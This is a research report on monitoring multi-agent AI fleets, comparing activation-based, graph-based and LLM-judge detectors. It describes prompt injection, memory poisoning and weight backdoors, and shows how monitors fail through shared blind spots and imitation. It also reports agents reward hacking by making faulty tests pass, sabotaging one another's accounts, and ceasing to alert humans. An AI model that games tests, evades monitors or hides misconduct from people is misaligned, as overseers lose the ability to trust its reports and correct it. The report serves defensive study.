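Other faults leave little trace in any log. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent investigating a breakdown may run without errors and still stop before finding the cause. If the plan was bad, there may be no faulty agent, because each one did its assigned work correctly.

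The least accessible evidence is the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Recording them, like re-running an instance, requires access to the model itself. They are appealing because a planted instruction may change them even when an attacker has worded it like an ordinary sentence.

### Two detectors that learn from the graph

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, both from 2025, look for compromised agents in the graph of messages. In *MAADBENCH*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) prepared the input for both methods by drawing an arrow from agent A to agent B if B acts after A. They attached an embedding of its standing instructions to each agent. To each arrow, they attached the time the step took and an embedding of the text that A passed on.

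G-Safeguard feeds this into a *graph neural network*. Each layer of the network updates an agent's numbers by combining them with those of the agents connected to it. After two layers, an agent's numbers reflect its own output, its neighbours and their neighbours. An agent that answers "no" may look normal by itself but suspicious among neighbours that all answered "yes" to the same question. The network turns each agent's final numbers into a score, and the system cuts off any agent whose score is too high.

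The network learns from graphs in which someone has marked the compromised agents, so it needs labelled examples beforehand, as the trained classifiers for robots do.

BlindGuard needs no labelled attacks because it creates its own abnormal examples. It takes recordings of normal agents, distorts the numbers that describe some of them, and trains a network to tell the distorted versions from the originals. The training method, *contrastive learning*, makes the network's descriptions of similar cases more alike and those of different cases less alike. Because the detector learns from artificial distortions, it will work only to the extent that real misbehaviour changes the numbers in a similar way.

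According to *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), both methods also assume that agents work in rounds. In a *synchronous* system, every agent acts once per round and then reads the others' latest messages. In an *asynchronous* system, each agent acts whenever its next task is ready, so some act many times while others wait. A graph of an asynchronous system at any moment therefore mixes recent messages with outdated ones, and may look quite different from the graphs used in training.

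### Reading the model's internal state

Xu and colleagues built a detector called AcMAS that ignores the graph and uses activations. It works as follows:

1. When an agent finishes a response, AcMAS records the activations of the model's last layer at the last token. This gives a long list of numbers, h, which depends on everything the agent has read and written.
2. Beforehand, AcMAS has recorded the same numbers from agents known to be behaving normally. It scales each list to length 1 and averages them to get a prototype, μ.
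3. It measures how far the agent's state points away from the prototype:

δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

4. If δ exceeds 0.12, AcMAS flags the agent.

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If the two lists point in nearly the same direction, δ is close to zero. An agent with a δ of 0.05 would pass, but one with a δ of 0.20 would not.

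In synchronous systems, AcMAS also adjusts the prototype after each round, giving 70% weight to the old prototype and 30% to the average of the agents it just judged normal. The standard therefore depends partly on the group, as in the crossregulation detector. In asynchronous systems, the prototype stays fixed, so the method is closer to checking an agent against a prediction.

Xu and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. Some agents received misleading passages written in the style of ordinary reference text. Others received doctored tool results, such as a budget note containing a request to give a stranger permanent access to the user's front door. The rest had false information in their memory, such as that Groundhog Day falls on 15 March.

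They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision P with recall R, the share of compromised agents that the detector flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the average over five sets of tasks, with agents running the open model GPT-OSS-20B.

| Detector | F1, synchronous | F1, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.71 | 0.43 |
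| BlindGuard | 0.56 | 0.33 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.38 for graph-based methods in the asynchronous setting matches the average of G-Safeguard's and BlindGuard's scores. AcMAS leads G-Safeguard alone by about 0.50, rather than the 0.55 given in the abstract. G-Safeguard's scores also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of around 0.3, while those of AcMAS never exceeded 0.04.

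Recording the activations and computing the distance adds about 0.2% to the model's response time, and 50 normal recordings are enough for a good prototype. In groups of 8 to 80 agents that all ran the same model, accuracy stayed above 97% for each of four models. Because AcMAS examines each agent separately, the computation grows in proportion to the number of agents.

The F1 scores would be much lower in a large fleet with few deviants. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal cases. Given that rate, its precision and recall imply that about half of the cases it judged were malicious, although Xu and colleagues say they compromised at most 40% of the agents. If one of 10,000 agents were hijacked and the error rates stayed the same, the operator would have to check several hundred false alarms, and F1 would fall to about 0.004.

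Some of the detector's accuracy may also come from differences that a real attack wouldn't produce. In the memory attack example that Xu and colleagues print, the honest agents' instructions tell them to answer a query and discuss it with others. The attackers' instructions tell them to answer from the supplied passages and then convince the others. Since the recorded activations depend on the whole context, they could differ because the instructions are worded differently or because one agent has passages to read.

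A test in which the task changed strengthens this doubt. Xu and colleagues built a prototype from 100 normal recordings of agents answering common-sense questions, then applied it to agents using tools. AcMAS flagged every normal agent. The false-positive rate was still 100% after they added 100 recordings from the new task, and fell to 16% with 200 and 7% with 300. Building a new prototype takes only 50 to 100 recordings, which is a modest burden if the operator knows the job has changed. A fleet with many different jobs would probably need a prototype for each one.

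Xu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work. Such an attacker could change an agent's behaviour in small steps, so that the adjustable prototype shifts with it.

### Repairing an agent instead of removing it

G-Safeguard and BlindGuard deal with a suspect by cutting it off. This can ruin a task if the suspect was the only agent doing a necessary part of it. AcMAS instead has the agent write its response again while it pulls the agent's internal state towards the prototype:

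corrected h = h + λ(μ − h), where λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), kept between 0 and 1

An agent with a δ of 0.20 gets a λ of about 0.35, so its state moves about a third of the way. Only about 5% of compromised agents in the calibration data exceeded the upper limit of 0.35.

The difference was largest on questions that five specialised agents had to answer together, each supplying one step. Removing suspects with G-Safeguard cut the share of tasks that ended with any answer, right or wrong, from 96% to 68%, while with AcMAS it stayed at 96%. With AcMAS, 61.9% of answers were exactly right, compared with 35.5% with G-Safeguard and 4.4% with no defence. Without an attack, the figure was 62.1%. Only flagged agents need the extra response, which takes about 12% of the model's normal response time.

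It is less clear how the correction achieves this. In one worked example, a group has to name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. One agent has a false memory that Tolkien was born in England. After the correction, the agent gives his birthplace as Bloemfontein, and the group correctly answers South Africa. But the correction doesn't delete the false memory, and the prototype can't contain Tolkien's birthplace because it is an average over many unrelated tasks. The model presumably knew the birthplace from training or found it elsewhere in its context. A correction of this kind couldn't restore a fact the model had no other way of knowing, such as a customer's new address.

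Repairing an agent also matters less in a fleet of copies than in a team of specialists. If one of 10,000 agents with the same job goes wrong, the operator can usually end that session and start another with a clean context. But if a web page or stored memory caused the problem, the new session will read it too unless the operator removes it.

### Twenty-five detectors and an escape room

All of these results come from attacks that researchers planted. Ma and colleagues instead tested detectors on mistakes that agents make by themselves. Their benchmark puts a team of agents in a text-based escape room, where they solve puzzles by adjusting instruments such as clocks, compasses and scales.

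For each puzzle, an observer agent picks the real clue from among fakes. A solver works out the maths or programming problem on the clue, and the observer then finds the instrument it refers to. Another agent converts the solver's answer into the right unit and adds it to the instrument's reading, and the observer checks whether that solved the puzzle. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can lock or unlock others, so a planner has to choose the order in which to solve them.

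The software that generates a room also computes the right answer to every step, so it can label each action as right or wrong without a human or AI judge. Researchers can therefore produce fresh labelled data whenever new models come out.

Ma and colleagues generated 200 rooms and ran five models in them: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. They did this with and without tools for converting units and, for most models, at three levels of randomness, which gave 5,200 recorded runs, or *traces*. Opus 4.8 completed only 48% of the rooms, and GPT-4.1 completed 17%.

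They compared detectors on 17,180 actions from the less random runs, 19.68% of which were wrong. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong action higher than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

| What the detector had to learn from | Best result | Some other results |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60, Gemma 4 | 0.54 to 0.59 for other sizes of Gemma 4; 0.38 to 0.54 for conventional methods |
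| Normal actions only | 0.70, DOMINANT | 0.60 for a one-class support vector machine; 0.42 for BlindGuard |
| A small share of labelled errors | 0.80, DeepSAD and G-Safeguard | 0.57 to 0.63 for Gemma 4 with six examples |
| Full labels | 0.88, XGBoost | 0.86 for a random forest; 0.83 for G-Safeguard |

XGBoost, the best performer, is a general-purpose method that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. It used token counts, response times, and an embedding of everything the team had written up to that step, but not the graph. DOMINANT, which did use a graph, learns to reconstruct normal graphs from a compressed description and treats whatever it reconstructs badly as suspicious.

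BlindGuard's score of 0.42 means that it tended to rate wrong actions as more normal than right ones. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, its AUROC was around 0.80 in synchronous systems. The scores probably differ because a hijacked agent disagrees with its neighbours, while an unintentional arithmetic mistake looks much like a correct sum and may spread to the next agent without disagreement.

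A detector can also have a good AUROC but perform poorly on its top suspects, the only ones an operator has time to investigate. DOMINANT ranked actions fairly well overall, but its F1 was only 0.27, compared with 0.18 for random guessing. Even XGBoost reached only 0.59. For both, Ma and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of errors in the test data, which an operator wouldn't know.

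The results of the trained methods may also be somewhat inflated. Ma and colleagues split the data at random by action, using 80% for training and the rest for testing. A detector could therefore be trained on some steps of a run and tested on others from the same run, where much of the preceding text is the same.

### Mistakes that look reasonable

The planner's errors were the hardest to detect. Averaged over all detectors, the AUROC for choosing the next puzzle was 0.51, barely better than chance. In one of the rooms, solving the puzzle with the scale first looks harmless because it unlocks another instrument and locks none, but it makes the room impossible to finish, which becomes apparent several moves later. The choice does not look unusual when the planner makes it, so a detector would have to work out the consequences to detect the error.

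Checking whether a puzzle was solved doesn't reveal these errors either. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of wrong actions occurred in puzzles that the team still solved. Every planning error with available data was in this group, because a bad choice of puzzle causes problems in later ones.

Errors often came in chains, with one agent misreading a clue and others building on the result. This makes it easy to blame the wrong agent. The four methods with full labels caught 64% to 68% of the last errors in a chain but only 17% to 41% of the first. G-Safeguard had the widest gap, catching 68% of the last errors and 17% of the first. An operator who acted on its alarms would mostly remove agents that had received bad input and leave in place the agent that made the first error.

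The pattern doesn't hold for every detector. Detectors that didn't use labelled errors caught at most a third of the last errors in a chain, and some caught almost none, so the average over all 25 detectors was 29% for both first and last errors. Errors in the middle were easiest to catch, at 47%. DOMINANT caught the most first errors, 53%, but only 2% of the last ones.

How well a detector works also depends on the model behind the agents. Errors by DeepSeek-R1 were generally easier to detect than errors by the GPT models, and the AUROC of one language-model detector varied by almost 0.4 across models. Detectors trained on labelled errors varied less. An operator that moves a running fleet to a newer model, as OpenAI did during its work on fluid flow, can't assume that the old detector will work as well as before.

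### What a language-model judge costs

A language model used as a detector can read a trace and look for logical errors, which a token count can't reveal. In the benchmark, it cost roughly a hundred times as much to run as a conventional detector. The largest version of Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, took 6.2 hours on one high-end chip to process about 70 million tokens, while the conventional methods each took 3 to 26 minutes on a cheaper chip.

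Using a hundred times as much compute may still be practical if the original amount is small. At the speed of the benchmark, about 130 chips could have kept up with everything OpenAI's agents wrote while working on fluid flow, a small number compared with the hardware that 10,000 agents need. The real number would be higher, because a judge often has to reread earlier text to understand a step.

Accuracy is the bigger obstacle. Without examples in the prompt, Gemma's AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.60, and larger versions were not consistently better. With three normal and three abnormal examples, accuracy began to improve with size, and the largest version reached 0.63. All four versions are small by current standards, so the benchmark doesn't show how well the strongest models would do as judges.

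### One deviant among thousands of copies

Neither set of experiments tests a large fleet of copies run by an operator. In the escape rooms, about one action in five was wrong, the agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, and each had a different role. The AcMAS trials did include hostile instructions and agents that shared a model, but the largest group had 80 members, and attackers made up at least a large minority.

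Having many agents to compare may make detection easier. An escape room has only one planner, so a detector can't compare its choices with those of other planners in the same position. With 2,000 agents doing the same job, that comparison is possible, and some choices that look reasonable by themselves might stand out. But an agent that deviates on purpose can copy the others' token counts, timing and style, which an agent making an honest mistake wouldn't do.

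A realistic test would need about 30,000 normal runs to check the false-alarm rate for a fleet of 10,000 agents, nearly six times the number of traces in the whole benchmark. The runs would be affordable. Ma and colleagues spent $394 on their 5,200 traces, so 30,000 would cost about $2,300 at the same rate, though longer and more realistic tasks would cost more. Someone would also have to decide what counts as normal in tasks that, unlike escape rooms, have no answer key.

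### A commercial detector

Companies already offer this kind of monitoring as a service. Google's version, Agent Anomaly Detection, was in private preview in September 2026, according to Pogorelec's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (2026). It complements an older Google service. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reports that the older service watches for familiar signs of a break-in, such as connections to known malicious addresses.

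Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers of analysis:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the logs and pick out unusual sessions.
2. A slower analysis examines those sessions, decides whether each one is a threat, and explains the decision in words.
3. A detailed analysis goes through the individual tool calls in the session, including their inputs and what had happened before.

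Pogorelec reports that a language model reasons about flagged sessions, and gives the example of an agent that looks up items in a warehouse. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its lookup tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the pattern is unusual. It could be a stocktake or the theft of the company's data. Counting calls can show only that the session is unusual, so deciding which it is requires analysing what the user asked for and what the agent was supposed to do.

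The layers save a lot of money. Suppose the language model costs a hundred times as much per session as the first scan, as in the escape-room benchmark. If the scan sends 5% of sessions to the language model, the total cost is 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per session, instead of 100 for using the language model on every session. But a deviant session that the first scan doesn't flag never reaches the language model. If the scan did no better than chance, it would flag only 5% of the deviant sessions, and several of the cheap, unlabelled methods in the benchmark performed close to chance.

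The service looks for agents that misuse tools, exceed their permissions, get stuck in loops, abandon their assigned role or consume far too many resources. According to Google Cloud, the service analyses logs separately from the running agents to avoid slowing them down. This means an agent may already have carried out a harmful action before the service flags it. The overview gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, so a customer can't use it to estimate how many alarms a fleet of thousands would produce.

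Some of the service's conditions could also leave agents unchecked. It covers only agents that are built with Google's Python development kit and run on Google's platform, and their logs must include the full text of prompts and responses. Agents that don't meet these conditions don't appear in the service's list. Qualifying agents are immediately listed as "monitored", but the service doesn't examine their logs until the customer turns on the analysis for each one.

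Pogorelec quotes a Google engineer as saying that the company is working on a way for customers to define anomalies for their own business, using ordinary language combined with fixed rules, and test the definitions on past traffic. This would help prevent false alarms about a healthy agent with an unusual job, such as the only one told to delete old files.

Another Google tool looks for failures that many sessions have in common. InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) describes software that examines recorded sessions of deployed agents, checks whether apparent failures recur, and searches the agents' source code for the cause. In a replay of 32 sessions, agents had skipped seat selection in 15 and left out a customer's dietary preference in seven. After developers changed the agents' instructions, these counts fell to two and zero. A search for outliers could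 easily have missed the seating problem, since it occurred in nearly half of the sessions.

### Triggers that have not fired

Every detector in this section depends on a deviation that has already begun to affect what an agent writes, does or computes. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes attacks whose instructions arrive weeks before they take effect. A document that an agent reads during a routine search can plant a false entry in its long-term memory, and the entry may influence a different session much later. In one experiment that Chu cites, attackers succeeded in planting such entries 98.2% of the time just by sending the agent ordinary-looking queries.

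An operator could look for a false memory by comparing what different agents have stored, since only particular agents hold it. A *backdoor* in the weights is harder to find because every copy of the model carries it. Someone who tampers with a model's training can teach it to behave normally until it meets a certain phrase or situation, and then to do something else. Until that trigger appears, no copy behaves differently from the others. Comparing activations with recordings of normal behaviour is unlikely to help at that stage either, because the recordings would come from the same tampered model.

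If a backdoor's trigger appears in only one agent's context, that agent may become an outlier that a detector could catch. If the trigger is something every agent encounters, such as a date, they all change together and comparing them won't reveal the backdoor. An operator can try to set off a backdoor in advance by testing the model with many inputs, but has to guess what the trigger might be.

Chu reviewed 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026 and reports that no benchmark among them evaluates attacks that build up across sessions or lie dormant in the weights. But the survey also cites a benchmark of eight kinds of backdoor in language models, so the gap seems to concern agents more than the models themselves.

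## Shared errors and imitation among copies

Comparing copies does not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because every copy carries it. A milder form of this problem affects most methods that rely on the group. Outlier detectors, peer tests and agreement rules mostly assume that the majority of members behave correctly, and a vote among monitors also assumes that their mistakes are independent. Copies of one model can break both assumptions, because they may overlook the same things and imitate one another's misconduct.

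### Programs that failed together

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether failures were independent in 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and the students were told not to discuss the project with one another.

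Each program passed 200 acceptance tests, then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

In Knight and Leveson's study, students working separately made some of the same programming mistakes. For example, more than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that the angle can also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They studied only one small program and warned against generalising from it. Still, their students had different educations and worked apart, whereas copies of an AI model have the same training.

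### How often language models make the same mistake

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher among models from the same company and among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

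A monitor often gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so it matters whether several monitors are wrong on the same cases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority opinion of 100 people counted as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

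A standard formula converts such overlaps into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Kohli measured a ρ of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth at most 1/ρ, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of sentences that people also disagreed about, but the nine judges were worth only 2.0 independent ones on a separate task, choosing the better of two answers.

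*SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to language models that checked product data. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied it to models that chose the better of two responses.

| Source | Judges | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
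| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The effective number of votes describes how much random variation a panel averages out. It doesn't directly give the majority's error rate, which also depends on which judges err together, but it shows how easily an operator could overrate agreement. When Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses by treating every vote as a separate observation, they got a statistically significant difference in up to 28% of samples where a test that allowed for shared errors found none. A sequential test would have the same fault if it multiplied in five monitors' verdicts on the same step as though they were independent.

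Models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

None of these experiments used identical copies as judges. The closest case is a pair that Hossain and colleagues trained from the same open model, changing only the random seed. The pair's errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The errors of true copies would presumably overlap more, since only their contexts and random draws differ. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 copies started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

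### Five monitors with one blind spot

Suppose that five monitors review every act in a fleet, that each one misses 20% of bad acts, and that the majority decides. If the misses are independent, the majority misses a bad act only when at least three monitors do:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

Now suppose the five are copies with a shared blind spot, so they all miss the same 10% of bad acts. To miss 20% overall, each must also miss one in nine of the remaining acts. If these other misses are independent, the majority misses the whole blind spot plus about 1.2% of the remaining acts, which comes to 11% of all bad acts.

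| Number of monitors | Independent misses | Shared blind spot of 10% | Misses that always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% | 20% |
| 15 | 0.4% | 10.0% | 20% |

Adding copies can lower the miss rate in the middle column to 10%, but no lower. A stricter voting rule doesn't change that limit. If a single vote were enough to raise an alarm, five independent monitors would miss only 0.03% of bad acts, but the copies would still miss 10%. The operator would also get many more false alarms.

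The example is not extreme, since a blind spot of this size gives two monitors' misses a correlation of 0.44, below the 0.53 that *SynthAVE* measured between judges of the same family.

The calculation may even be too optimistic when the monitors are copies of the agent they watch, because it assumes that bad acts fall into the blind spot no more often than chance would predict. An agent that goes wrong by mistake often fails to see the problem, and its copies are likely to miss it too. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models' work. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially ones from the same company, because it counted shared mistakes as correct.

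### Do models favour their own work?

Copies might also judge one another leniently because they prefer text like their own, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for shared errors. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight of 20 models favoured their own outputs over equally good ones, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) re-examined four influential studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges being unsure which answer was better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) detected no extra preference for a model's own text over other models' text.

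AI judges may still slightly favour their own model family when assessing safety. Across 7,489 verdicts on child-safety responses in *CAREBench* (2026), judges were modestly less likely to call a response unacceptable if it came from their own family.

Whether a model reviews work in the conversation that produced it seems to matter more. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code and actions, either later in the conversation that had produced them or in a fresh one. Ratings in the original conversation were more lenient. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code written under a prompt injection when it rated the code in the original conversation. GPT-5 separated its own correct patches from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh conversation, and 0.89 when it rated each patch in the response that had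 produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not cause this leniency. An operator can therefore avoid most of the problem by giving the review to a new instance, even one with the same weights.

### When cheating becomes normal

A new instance may pick up bad behavior from what other instances have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and the design and predictions of each experiment were fixed in advance.

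Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions were not to change the tests or write special code for test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that input.

Most of the experiments used copies of GPT-5.6 Luna, of which 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work.

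A third of the agents in these teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to imitate. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

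Susceptibility varied widely by model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

In one experiment, catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. Another copy of GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the submissions and approved only one of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, almost all labelled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. The model therefore often cheated when writing code, even though it could recognise cheating when reviewing it. One likely reason is that agents could still learn from the rejected code how to make the faulty test pass.

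To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the other agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

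That comparison probably overstates the influence of neighbours somewhat, because a problem that tempts one agent to cheat will also tempt its neighbours, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. When the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### A detector that flags the honest agents

When agents imitate one another, an outlier detector can flag the honest ones. Suppose 15 of 16 agents have copied a cheat, while the last has submitted correct code and reported the faulty test. The crossregulation rule tolerates whatever is common, so it would accept the 15, whose code passes every test, and flag the one whose code fails. A rule that discards extreme values could drop the honest agent's report for the same reason. Re-running the cheats on a trusted machine would reproduce them exactly and reveal no fault.

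Cheating agents can escape detection even when they are a minority of the fleet. A detector that looks for rare behaviour will probably ignore something that 30% of agents do. A detector that compares each agent with its neighbours can also fail where most of those neighbours cheat. If 30% of a fleet cheated and the cheaters were scattered at random, about 7% of agents would have at least four cheaters among six neighbours. That share would be higher if cheating clustered, as it does when it spreads from neighbour to neighbour. Comparing each agent with the whole fleet would avoid the problem of local majorities, but would raise more false alarms about agents with unusual jobs.

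An honest agent can try to persuade the other copies, but they don't reliably listen. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice in which the facts they all knew favored the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favored the right one. Groups using its Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using its other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

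### A smaller effect from chat messages

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found much less imitation with similar programming tasks. They put three copies of one model in a team with a scripted fourth agent. In some teams, this agent announced in the chat that it had written in the expected answer because everyone does it. In others, it said that it had left the test failing and explained why, and in the rest it posted nothing.

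Across seven models and 1,260 agents, 66.2% cheated after the scripted agent's message set a bad example, 55.7% after it set a good one, and 62.9% when the scripted agent was silent. The rates varied widely between models. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did, without reading the chat. DeepSeek V4 Pro was easier to influence, cheating 98% of the time after the bad example, 45% after the good one, and 78% after silence.

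Several differences in design could explain why the overall effect was smaller than in Vaid's experiments. The message contained no code to copy and no sign that the cheat had been accepted. The agents also read in their instructions that they had already failed three times, which may have raised the rate of cheating so much that the message could add little to it. Many agents had also cheated before the message arrived. In the first test run, 86% of GPT-5.6 Sol agents already had code that passed the faulty test.

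The bad example also gave agents an excuse for cheating. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% of those that read the scripted agent's message, or had the chance to, described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% when the scripted agent was silent. Some called it the team's norm or established practice. A monitor that read such an explanation might mistake it for a real instruction from the operator.

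### Do agents report one another?

Peer monitoring requires agents to report the misconduct they notice as well as avoid it themselves. In the teams where the scripted agent admitted to cheating, about 30% of agents mentioned the cheating in their final reports. Ozer and colleagues found that the rate depended mostly on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the cheating at least 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5.5 87%, but no other model exceeded 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor would review the chat made no reliable difference (31% with the warning, 29% without).

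Having many witnesses may not make up for a low reporting rate. If 20 agents each had an independent 5% chance of reporting what they saw, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. But copies in similar situations tend to make the same choice, so all 20 may report in one case and none in another.

Training can also change how often agents report. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small organisation, with one copy as chief executive and up to eight as specialists. The copies shared the same weights, and training rewarded them for their collective result. At ten points during training, the researchers ran the organisation 30 times through each of a set of scenarios that called for alerting a human.

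In one scenario, other agents pressed the copies to join a cyberattack on a simulated service. The copies never took part, but the share of runs in which any of them told the human evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to 20%, and then to between 0% and 3%. For most of that time, the copies' reasoning still mentioned the option of alerting the team in nearly every run. Reporting also fell to almost nothing in a scenario about agents taking control from humans, but it recovered in a third, where managers wanted engineers to sign a false safety report.

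Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but did not test this. They modelled the scenarios on an incident in July 2026 in which isolated agents coordinated through an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

Copies that don't report one another aren't necessarily protecting one another. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program in different languages. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began disabling one another's accounts and killing one another's processes. Some disguised their malicious code as another agent's work. An operator who receives one agent's report about another therefore needs logs that the agents can't alter to establish who did what.

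### Why a team misses what one agent would catch

People in a group sometimes fail to act because each expects someone else to, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in teams of well-behaved agents. In the main test, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both with the patient data provided, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money.

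In one condition, a single agent wrote a whole program to detect sepsis. In the other, a manager divided the work among eight coders, all copies of the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two other models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's results on one task are therefore weak evidence of how its teams will behave on another.

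Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the teams did each of these less often than the single agent, although they had nine agents that could have done so. Coders mostly kept to their assigned parts, and some noticed a danger but explained it away or left it to someone else.

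The researchers then estimated how much each arrangement improved on the plain team, on average across the five models, and how much of that improvement those three behaviours could explain.

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
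| One coder as safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped in a different way, by making each coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

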